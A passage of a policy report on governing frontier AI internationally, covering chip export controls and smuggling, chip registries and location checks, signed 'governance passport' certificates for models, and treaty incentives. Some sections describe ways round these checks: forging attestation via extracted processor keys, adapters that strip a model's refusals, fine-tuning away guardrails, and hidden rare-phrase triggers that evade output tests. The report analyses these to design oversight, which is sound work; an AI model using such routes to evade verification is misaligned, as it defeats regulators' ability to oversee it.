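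The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement are political arrangements that coordinate sellers without a binding treaty. Members agree on a list of goods to control, then each writes the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. They also tell one another about refusals, so that a buyer turned down in Germany can't quietly place the same order in Japan. A Nuclear Suppliers Group member is expected to consult the government that refused before approving essentially the same sale. Wassenaar members can approve it without consulting, but for dual-use goods they are supposed to tell the others afterwards. Neither club compares a country's total purchases with its needs.

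Both clubs decide by consensus, so one member can block a change. China's objections have kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group since it applied in 2016. Russia belongs to Wassenaar, and Western governments say it has blocked most additions to the control lists since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They have responded by adopting controls outside Wassenaar. In 2024 the United States coordinated with partners to introduce controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and it waived licences for many exports to countries with matching rules. The EU added similar items to its own list in 2025.

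The United States imposed its controls on AI chips without going through Wassenaar. An agreement among sellers suits a policy of denying goods to outsiders, and it can work while a few countries control the supply. It is a poor model for a safety treaty meant to get buyers to accept inspections, because buyers are not members and make no commitments. If an AI treaty copied the shared lists, it would need a voting rule like ICAO's instead of consensus.

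### American chip licences in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of AI chips. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Two BIS rules set out most of the current policy. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) dates from January, and *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November.

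| Destination or user | Rule as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China, chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 | BIS decides case by case, if the exporter meets a list of conditions |
| Buyers in China, better chips | BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate | Licence required; outside China, BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence required since 19 November; American-owned buyers exempt if the exporter reports the sale |
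| Data centres anywhere that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies | Licence required since 19 November, decided case by case |

Sales of H200-class chips to China must meet detailed conditions. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, though it may do so by sampling. The buyer has to screen its customers, and the applicant must list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year, few enough for officials to read each one closely.

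In the November rule, BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. This is the closest thing in current AI policy to a penalty for regulatory havens, but the United States alone decides which countries to penalise, and the rule being evaded is an American export control.

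### How many chips get through?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, extrapolated from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Its median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000, so the low end of Epoch's range is fairly well supported.

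In December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. If each chip were an H100 drawing one kilowatt, that would be about 1.5 million chips, near the top of Epoch AI's range, though the report's figure may include deliveries from 2026.

A gap in server trade data looks much like the missing morphine. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a port without clearing customs, but a gap this large on a known smuggling route is harder to explain that way.

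The Malaysian figures also show a limit of the comparison with drugs. Chinese customs apparently recorded the servers without objecting, and American export law gives China no reason to turn them away. In the drug system, Country B wants to know where its morphine went, but here the receiving government benefits from the diversion. Import certificates can't solve this problem unless the importing state has its own reasons to join the scheme.

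### Subsidiaries and rented chips

A company that can't import chips into China can try to buy them elsewhere through a subsidiary. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS has required a licence for such sales since November 2023 and confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied. The exporter still has to find out who owns the buyer. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely routes for restricted chips, including purchases by universities, shipments through South-East Asia and a large importer with a complicated ownership structure.

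Renting chips was easier because it was mostly legal until November 2026. According to the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. This left Chinese companies free to train models in South-East Asian data centres. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* American investigators are also looking into whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

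The new rule requires a licence if a data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are networked to work as one. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

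An H100 scores roughly 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, they would need a little over a year for a training run at the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. That is too slow for a company competing at the frontier, but it might be fast enough for someone with one dangerous purpose, especially as the compute needed for a given capability falls. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products and videos, so a data centre could describe its work as recommendations and do something else. BIS would need access to its records to find out.

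### Registries, location checks and data-centre licences

An export licence records what a government allowed on the day of the sale. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls alone can't verify what happens to a chip afterwards. Several additions could help, each by supplying different information.

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and every later transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry like this and checks on buyers. Because so few factories make advanced chips, the registry could start from a nearly complete count. If manufacturers reported sending 100,000 chips to Malaysia and the owners there registered 80,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 20,000. Unlike inspectors looking for missing morphine, they would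 have serial numbers to search for.

A registry would also allow a ceiling like the one for drugs. The number of patients limits a country's medical need for morphine, but its demand for chips has no obvious limit. Officials could instead base the ceiling on electricity supply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country's data centres have connections for 300 megawatts. They can run about 300,000 H100s, so if the country requests 400,000, officials should ask what the other 100,000 are for. Newer chips draw more power, so officials would need a separate figure for each model.

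A registry still relies on owners to say where their chips are. A location check tests this by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 km

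If the chip replied to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it would have to be within 500 km of the server. From Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, a reply over fibre would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, because networks get congested, but a chip that never replies quickly should be inspected. Leaving a relay in Malaysia wouldn't help a smuggler, since the signal would still have to travel to the chip and back. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could beat the test, so the hardware has to protect the key well.

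Congress may soon require chip exporters to use a mechanism for detecting diverted chips. Under the Chip Security Act, the options would include inspections, company attestations and location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips. Nvidia has not confirmed this publicly. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills that the committee's members want in the annual defence bill.

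The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March leaves the choice of mechanism largely to the Commerce Department and allows up to a year before exporters must use one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill describes inspections as "periodic". An owner who knows the inspection date can borrow chips to fill the empty racks. Random visits at short notice would be much better, though inspectors would need the host government's permission.

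Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is. A chip can sit in its approved rack in Malaysia while a developer in another country uses it to train a dangerous model, so its use must also be controlled. A data-centre licence would do this by requiring operators to check their customers and refuse anyone without the right certificate. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) describes a similar scheme, in which BIS could approve a foreign data centre in advance and American exporters could then ship chips there without a separate licence each time. The host government also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). A safety treaty could replace that assurance with jurisdictional certification, so that a data centre would lose its supply of new chips if its government stopped supervising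 it properly.

Operators already hold much of the information that inspectors would want. Ansari rates cloud providers' billing records as usable now and reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Those tests involved cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

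Chips could eventually count their own operations and stop at a licensed limit. Ansari describes one design in which thousands of small security blocks on each chip would track an allowance, using less than 1 percent of the chip's area. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. Of the 20 hardware mechanisms Ansari surveyed, the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. For the next few years, a chip treaty would have to rely mainly on registries, customer records, inspections and simple location checks.

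### Why model weights are harder to license

The formula for missing morphine works because shipping a kilogram out of a warehouse reduces the stock there by a kilogram. The same is true of chips, but not of a model's weights, which can be copied. A developer could send a copy abroad and keep the original, so its records would still balance and no importing state would have a shortage to report.

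Weights are also easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, can be transferred in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and can then be copied any number of times. Chips are heavy, need large amounts of electricity and come from very few factories, and a buyer cannot copy the ones it already has.

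The United States tried to license weights in January 2025, when BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS never enforced the control, and the November 2026 rule removed it. The government can still act against a particular company, as its June order to Anthropic showed, but such an order works only while the company controls every copy. A licence for weights could still help with planned transfers, such as a developer installing its model in a foreign data centre, because both parties have reasons to apply for one.

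### Is this about safety or rivalry?

China rejects the American controls. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry complained of interference in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries and threatened countermeasures.

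The American documents give the objection some support. The January rule cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and several of its conditions protect American customers' supply of chips. None of the conditions it describes concerns whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities. The controls have also become part of trade bargaining. In November 2025, under a truce with China, the United States suspended a rule extending export restrictions to companies owned by those already on its blacklist. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027. A government that thought the rule essential to preventing a catastrophe would presumably not have suspended it in a trade negotiation.

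BIS replies that the danger is real. According to the November rule, advanced models could help a hostile state develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. A safety treaty would share some of these concerns, and a control adopted out of rivalry can still slow the spread of a dangerous capability. But such a control does nothing about an American developer whose model causes an accident, and it gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make foreign licences much less important there.

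A treaty could use much of the same licensing system if every applicant faced the same test. Chinese and American data centres alike would get chips if they met the standard and be refused if they did not. The treaty could keep customer screening and independent testing, but it would have to drop the cap on China's share and the priority for American buyers. The United States would lose an advantage it has spent four years building, and so far neither government has offered the other such a deal.

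## Making documents that any border can check

A licence or safety certificate is only useful abroad if the recipient can tell it is genuine. A customs officer can't repeat the inspection behind it, and neither can a cloud company that a foreign developer asks to run its model. Border officers face the same problem every day with passports, including those from hostile governments. States made passports uniform without signing a passport treaty.

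### From a paper booklet to a chip

Before 1914 people could cross most European borders without a passport. France, Germany and Italy made passports compulsory when the First World War began, and neutral countries followed, according to The Conversation's *When world leaders thought you shouldn't need passports or visas*. Border officials then had to handle papers in many shapes and sizes. Delegates to a 1920 League of Nations conference in Paris agreed on a common booklet of 32 pages, 15.5 by 10.5 centimetres, in French and at least one other language, as UN Today's *The world's most travelled document* describes. They meant it as a stopgap and hoped governments would gradually abolish passports.

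The conference could only recommend the booklet, but governments adopted it widely. The League of Nations' *Passport System* (1937) reproduces replies in which Australia and the United Kingdom reported using the "international" type and China called its own passport identical to the recommended model. The common format put little burden on a government and made its citizens' journeys easier, but it did not oblige other governments to accept what was written in the passport. Irish passports followed the 1920 model, yet in 1926 the Irish official Seán O'Murchadha reported that Britain would not recognise them because they described the holder as a citizen of the Irish Free State instead of a British subject.

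ICAO began work on a machine-readable passport in 1968 and published its specifications in 1980 as Document 9303. Australia, Canada and the United States were the first to use them. ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 1* traces its authority to the Chicago Convention, which covers immigration formalities for air travellers. ICAO could therefore put a passport rule in an annex without any parliament having to ratify a new treaty. In 2005 its members approved a standard that required every state to issue machine-readable passports by April 2010 and passports that were not machine-readable to expire before 24 November 2015.

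Keesing Technologies' *Errors in travel documents* reports that an ICAO working group found 22 states having difficulty meeting the first deadline. Slavenas's *24 November 2015 Deadline* (2014) reports that a year before the second, only 85 of 191 states had answered ICAO's questionnaire. Of those, 79 expected to comply, but one Asian or Pacific state expected 1.5 million old passports to outlast the deadline, some until 2020. Slavenas, an ICAO officer, listed consequences including embarrassment and the chance that other states would refuse the old passports or make visas harder to get. India's Ministry of External Affairs had already told holders of handwritten passports, in a *Public Notice* (2013), that foreign governments might deny them a visa or entry.

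Neither deadline required a chip. Much of the pressure for chips came from the United States, which in 2002 required countries in its Visa Waiver Program to issue passports with biometric data in ICAO's format. ICAO had been studying biometrics since 1998, so Congress could refer to an international specification instead of writing its own. Congress postponed its deadline once, to October 2005, and the Department of Homeland Security then allowed another year for chips. Passports issued from 26 October 2006 had to contain a chip, and since April 2016 every traveller in the programme has needed a chip passport. If a government ignored the rule, its citizens would have to apply for visas.

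### Airlines at the check-in desk

Most travellers show their passport to an airline employee before they meet a border officer. Governments fine airlines for bringing in passengers without the right documents and usually make the airline fly those passengers back. A 2001 EU directive gives member states three ways to set the fine, one of which is a minimum of €3,000 per passenger. Airlines look up each country's entry requirements in Timatic, a shared database. ICAO's rules protect an airline from a fine if it can show that it took the necessary precautions.

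Fines move the document check to a place where the destination country has no officers. They also make airlines overcautious. If an airline earns €20 on a seat (an invented figure) and sees a 1 percent chance of a €3,000 fine, the expected fine is €30, so it is better off refusing the passenger. People fleeing persecution often can't get proper documents, and check-in staff aren't equipped to judge an asylum claim. The EU directive preserves states' duties to refugees, but those duties don't help a refugee who can't board.

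### How a border checks the chip

Suppose a Kenyan passenger lands in Amsterdam with a chip passport.

1. When Kenya issued the passport, a computer at the passport office calculated a digital fingerprint of each set of data on the chip, including the name and photograph. The office signed the fingerprints with a secret key.
2. In Amsterdam, a machine reads the printed lines on the photo page and uses them to unlock the chip. This makes it hard for a stranger to read a closed passport through someone's bag.
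3. The machine recalculates the fingerprints and checks the signature with the office's public key, which can test a signature but can't create one.
4. To confirm that this key really belongs to Kenya, the machine checks the key's certificate, which Kenya signed with a national root key. The Dutch authorities already hold the public half of the root key.
5. If the chip supports it, the machine sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key of its own that never leaves the chip.
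6. An officer or an automatic gate compares the photograph with the traveller's face.

If a forger changes even one character on the chip, the third step fails, as ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool Basics* explains. A forger who makes up a passport from scratch fails at the fourth step, because they have no key that Kenya has certified. An exact copy of a genuine chip passes both steps. ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 11* (2015) uses the random number to catch copies, but lets the issuing state choose whether to include this protection.

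The Dutch authorities need keys from every country whose passports they check. Since 2007 ICAO has run a Public Key Directory, which distributes the certificates for passport offices' everyday keys, along with lists of certificates that states have revoked. States get root certificates directly from one another or from "master lists" that participants publish in the directory, according to ICAO. Joining is voluntary and requires a fee. The directory had 110 participants by June 2026 (ICAO, 2026), so after almost two decades many states still don't share their keys this way.

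ICAO treats a passport as valid even if its chip can't be read, since the fault may not be deliberate, but asks border officers to inspect it more strictly. A forger can therefore destroy the chip and hope that the printed page passes inspection. ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool System Requirements* suggests that officers look for the symbol that marks a chip passport and find out whether the country still issues passports without chips.

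A signature also can't show that a document was stolen. In March 2014 two men boarded Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 with stolen Austrian and Italian passports. Both passports were in Interpol's database of lost and stolen documents, but nobody checked it before the men boarded. They had no known part in the aircraft's disappearance.

Borders must keep accepting old passport technology until the passports that contain it expire. According to Identity Week's *Deprecation of Basic Access Control (BAC)*, states must stop issuing chips with an older unlocking method by January 2028, but borders will have to support it until 2038. If AI certificates expired after six months, a treaty could drop a weak method much sooner.

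### Genuine passports for sale

A valid signature shows that Kenya's passport office issued the passport, but not how carefully the office checked the applicant or why it considered the applicant Kenyan. Countries that sell citizenship are a good test of this limit, because every passport they sell is genuine.

Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, sold citizenship for about $130,000, and its citizens could visit the EU without a visa. The European Commission found that Vanuatu processed applications too quickly to screen people properly, rejected almost nobody and had accepted applicants listed in Interpol's databases. In 2022 the EU suspended visa-free travel for holders of passports issued since 25 May 2015, when sales began to rise. It extended the suspension to all Vanuatu's citizens in 2023, including those born there, and removed the country from the visa-free list in December 2024.

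Malta's case was different. Foreigners could become Maltese, and therefore EU citizens, by paying €600,000 after three years of residence or €750,000 after one, along with a property commitment and a donation. Malta said that it screened applicants strictly, but in April 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled the scheme unlawful because it turned granting EU citizenship into a commercial transaction, so better background checks would not have made it lawful. The Court's own adviser had recommended the opposite result, so the law was far from obvious beforehand. Malta ended the scheme that summer.

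The EU could take Malta to court because Malta is a member. With other countries it has to use visa policy. Since the end of December 2025, it has been able to suspend a country's visa-free travel, initially for 12 months, solely for selling citizenship to people without a genuine link to that country. Previously the EU had to rely on broader grounds such as security.

An AI regulator could test models carelessly, the way Vanuatu screened applicants. Or it could test them well but grant certificates for reasons that other states reject, such as a promise to build a data centre. In both cases the signature on the certificate would still be valid, so other states would have to audit the regulator to find the problem.

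The EU could refuse Vanuatu passports issued after the trouble began because every passport carries an issue date. AI certificates would need trustworthy dates for the same purpose, but a dishonest regulator could backdate them. Web browsers have a partial answer to this problem. In 2011 an intruder used the Dutch company DigiNotar's systems to create false certificates for Google and other websites, and browsers stopped trusting all of the company's certificates. Google's Chrome now requires new website certificates to appear in public logs, where a late or unexpected entry is easier to spot.

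### A governance passport for AI

The record for an AI model could be short. It would name the model version, evaluator, tests and expiry date, and the home regulator would sign it. The full file behind a safety certificate contains secrets, so the record could include a cryptographic fingerprint of the file instead. Another state that later examined the file under a confidentiality agreement could then confirm that it was the version the regulator had used.

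The best-known proposal of this kind is the "governance passport", which Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of United Nations University, suggested in March 2026. Developers would keep auditable records of how they train, test, evaluate and monitor their models, and governments would require these records for market access. International institutions would help develop the measurements and verification methods. Marwala thinks a single global AI regulator is unlikely. A shared record would help smaller firms, which he worries are at a disadvantage under dozens of separate regimes because they can't afford the lawyers that large firms can.

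The proposed record is closer to a ship's logbook than a passport. The developer keeps it, and Marwala doesn't specify which authority would sign it or what result would justify refusing a model. Those details make a passport useful to a border officer, who needs a short answer from an issuer other than the traveller. A detailed log would still help the home regulator decide whether to issue the signed record.

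Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* proposes a similar "technology passport" along with registries, one of which would track each system's tests and updates and the experience of states that had already deployed it. This could help a country with few evaluators find out that a certified model had caused problems elsewhere, which it could not learn from the signature alone.

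Some related schemes already work. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing model files, and Nvidia began signing the models in its own catalogue. A user can confirm that Nvidia published a model file and that nobody has altered it since. China's regulator requires public generative AI services to display the name and filing number of the model they use. The government issues that number, but it is not a cryptographic signature and doesn't identify a particular set of weights.

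Other credentials are for agents, AI systems that act on someone's behalf. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that the European project WE BUILD and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure login, see the EU's digital identity wallet as a basis for trusting such agents. With a signed credential, an agent could prove to a shop that a named person had allowed it to spend up to €200. The shop would learn who was responsible for the purchase, but not whether the underlying model was safe. No government is publicly known to issue a signed safety credential for a frontier model.

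The passport checks carry over to AI unevenly:

| Trick | What stops it for passports | What could stop it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Altering or inventing a record | The state's signature | The regulator's signature |
| Using another's record | Comparing the photograph with the traveller | Comparing the fingerprint with the running model |
| Making an exact copy | A secret key inside the chip | A secret key inside the server's processor |
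| Using a cancelled record | Databases of lost and stolen passports | A list of withdrawn certificates |
| Finding a careless issuer | Nothing in the passport | Nothing in the record |

### Which model is running?

A border officer can compare a traveller's face with the passport photo, but someone who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers, so the company could show a certificate for one model while running another.

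Anyone with a model's weights can check them easily. A computer processing two gigabytes per second can fingerprint a one-terabyte model in a little over eight minutes. But a frontier developer won't give its weights to customers, and a matching file on a disk doesn't prove that the servers are using it.

One remedy is remote attestation. A processor uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a report of which program it is running. That program can fingerprint the model's weights as it loads them. Apple uses attestation for some of its AI features, so that an iPhone sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running software Apple has listed publicly. For a safety certificate, users' devices would have to require a report from the machine that answers them, because otherwise a developer could certify one server and send the traffic to others.

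But the developer often owns the server and can open it. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from modern server processors. With those keys they could forge attestation reports and defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Inspectors would therefore have to visit the data centres too, or seal the machines.

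Outsiders can also test a model by its answers. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the original weights, and found that 11 services gave statistically different answers. A foreign regulator could run tests like this without the developer's help if it had trusted reference answers. These tests work well for finding a substitute model or a heavily compressed one, but they would probably miss a model that behaved differently only after a rare phrase.

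A mathematical proof could in principle show that a given answer came from given weights, without revealing the weights. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That might be fast enough for an occasional spot check, but not for every request to a much larger model.

### Modified and copied models

Fingerprints are a crude way to detect changes. A developer who changes a single weight gets a new fingerprint and loses the certificate, even if the model behaves exactly as before. Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small extra file that alters its behaviour without changing the original weights or their fingerprint. A server could load a certified model, pass the check and then make a much more serious change by adding an adapter that removes the model's refusals. The record and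 the attestation report would both have to list everything that the server loads, including adapters and safety filters.

A company could issue a linked record for a legitimate fine-tuned version, identifying the original model, the company that changed it and the new tests. Other states could then trace the model's origin. They shouldn't apply the original's safety result to the new version, though, since Qi and colleagues removed a model's guardrails by fine-tuning it on only ten examples. The new version would have to be tested at least for its most dangerous abilities.

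Copying causes the opposite problem, because an exact copy of a model matches the genuine certificate. A passport chip is hard to copy because its secret key is hard to extract, but a model's weights contain no such key, and a thief who takes them has the whole model. The certificate could therefore name the approved operator and data centres, whose processors would hold a secret key. A thief could still run the model but couldn't easily pass as an approved operator.

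All of this depends on someone asking for the record, which cloud companies could do, much as airlines check passports. A government could fine a data centre for running a large model without a valid certificate, unless the data centre had made a proper check. Like airlines, cloud companies would probably become overcautious and turn away small developers whose certificates came from regulators they didn't know. A developer with its own data centre wouldn't have to go through a cloud company, and someone running an open-weight model on private hardware would never have to show anyone a certificate.

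## Bringing in states that stay outside

Audits, licences and certificates depend on governments agreeing to take part, and some will prefer not to. If the members of an AI treaty prevent a disaster that would have crossed borders, non-members escape it too, without restricting their own developers or paying for inspectors. Economists call this free-riding. Every state has the same incentive to stay out, so a treaty may attract no members even if it would benefit every state.

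In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett modeled how many states would remain in a treaty if each left as soon as it would benefit from leaving. In his model, large treaties held together only when they achieved little more than states would have achieved separately. His later book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) examines treaties that did better, above all the one protecting the ozone layer. Barrett argues that negotiators have to change what states gain by joining, and that any punishment for staying out must be one that members would carry out.

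### Ten states and a trade ban

Suppose ten equal states are considering a treaty. Joining costs a state 6 a year, and each member's compliance is worth 1 a year to every state, whether or not that state joins. A state that joins gets back only 1 of the 6 it spends, so it loses 5 whatever the others do. All ten therefore stay out, even though each would gain 4 if they all joined.

Now suppose that members stop trading with outsiders, and that each trading partner is worth 1. If k other states have joined, a new member can trade with those k, while a state that stays out can trade with the other 9 − k. Its net gain from joining is

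−5 + k − (9 − k) = −5 + (2k − 9) = 2k − 14

The table shows each state's net gain from joining, which is its benefits from compliance and trade minus the cost of membership. This gain is zero when seven other states are members, so a state joins only if at least eight others have.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9 |
| 1 | −5 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | 7 | 9 |
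| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 11 | 9 |
| 10 | 13 | – |

Only two of these outcomes are stable. If no state has joined, the first to do so reduces its payoff from 9 to −5. If every state has joined, one that leaves reduces its payoff from 13 to 9. At any membership in between, at least one state gains by joining or leaving. With five members, each gets 3 and would get 9 by leaving. With nine, the last outsider would gain 4 by joining.

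The ban therefore makes a good outcome possible but doesn't bring it about, because no state wants to ratify first. A minimum participation clause reduces this reluctance. If the treaty's duties and trade ban begin only after nine of the ten states have ratified, a state loses nothing by ratifying early, and the ninth ratification raises the payoff for each of the nine from 9 to 11. Requiring all ten to ratify would let any single state hold up the treaty until it got a better deal.

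Real states are far from equal. Suppose one of the ten is a large economy whose trade is worth 5 to each of the others, and it stays out. A small state that joins the other eight small ones gains 8 in trade with them but loses 5 in trade with the large one and a net 5 from membership itself, so it ends up 2 worse off. The treaty falls apart even though nine of the ten states would have accepted one that included all ten. In this example, any outsider worth more than three ordinary trading partners has that effect. The United States or China could easily be such an outsider for an AI treaty.

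### How the ozone treaty reached every country

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Governments responded with the Vienna Convention of March 1985, in which they promised research and cooperation but no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

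The Montreal Protocol had a minimum participation clause. It could take effect only once at least eleven states had ratified it and those states accounted for at least two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The consumption requirement was harder to meet, since eleven small countries could never have met it. The treaty took effect in January 1989.

Members then began to cut off trade with non-parties, banning first imports of CFCs, then exports, and then imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but concluded in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. An AI treaty would have the same trouble with products that an uncertified model helped to design. A non-party could avoid the bans if it reported its data and the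 members found that it was keeping to the limits.

South Korea, a big exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. Taiwan, which can't join UN treaties, adopted the controls on its own. Barrett gives the trade bans much of the credit for the treaty's wide membership. Members hardly ever had to enforce the bans against a large economy. This may be because the threat worked, but states also had other reasons to join, which could explain it too.

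China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, partly because of money, although it gave developing countries with low consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals a ten-year grace period from the start. Hundreds of millions of their people were about to buy a first refrigerator, and the two governments saw no reason to pay extra for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays a developing country's "agreed incremental costs", such as the extra expense of converting a foam factory. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developed and developing countries have seven seats each on the committee that approves the spending.

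The CFC phase-out also created a black market. Rich countries stopped ordinary production by 1996 while factories elsewhere kept producing them, and smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled and shipped them into the United States. In Miami, officials reportedly ranked the trade second only to cocaine. Members agreed in 1997 that every country must license its imports and exports, including those of used and recycled chemicals. Russia, which had admitted that it couldn't stop production on time, accepted limits on its exports and closed its factories in 2000 with donors' help.

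By September 2009 every UN member state had ratified the Montreal Protocol. The world has since eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals on the treaty's original list. A UN scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

There was one serious breach, involving CFC-11, a gas used in foam. Countries were supposed to have stopped making CFCs for almost all uses by 2010, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, using readings from stations in South Korea and Japan that catch air blowing off the Chinese mainland. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who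 admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. China's government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply.

China's official reports had shown almost no CFC-11 production. Scientists caught the cheating because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and anyone with the right instrument can measure it from another country, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace. Even with CFC-11, catching the cheating took about six years, and nobody located the rest of the increase in emissions because most of the world has no monitoring station nearby.

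### Why CFCs were easier to give up

Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, often at a higher price. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came to support international controls. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring very long-run benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. By those figures, the United States, the richest potential free-rider, would have gained even by acting alone, so it had no reason to free-ride. AI developers, by contrast, have no equally profitable substitute that removes the danger.

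American and Chinese leaders think that falling behind in AI could lose them a war. Generals had no such fear about giving up spray-can propellants, and armed forces could keep stockpiles of related chemicals for putting out fires in tanks and aircraft.

AI shares one of the ozone treaty's advantages for now, because very few companies make frontier models or the chips behind them. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, contrasts the slow, roughly linear loss of ozone with the exponential pace of AI. The ozone negotiators could spend two years on a convention that required no cuts, whereas Finke would impose restrictions at the start and decide later when to relax them.

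### Washington and Beijing in the autumn of 2026

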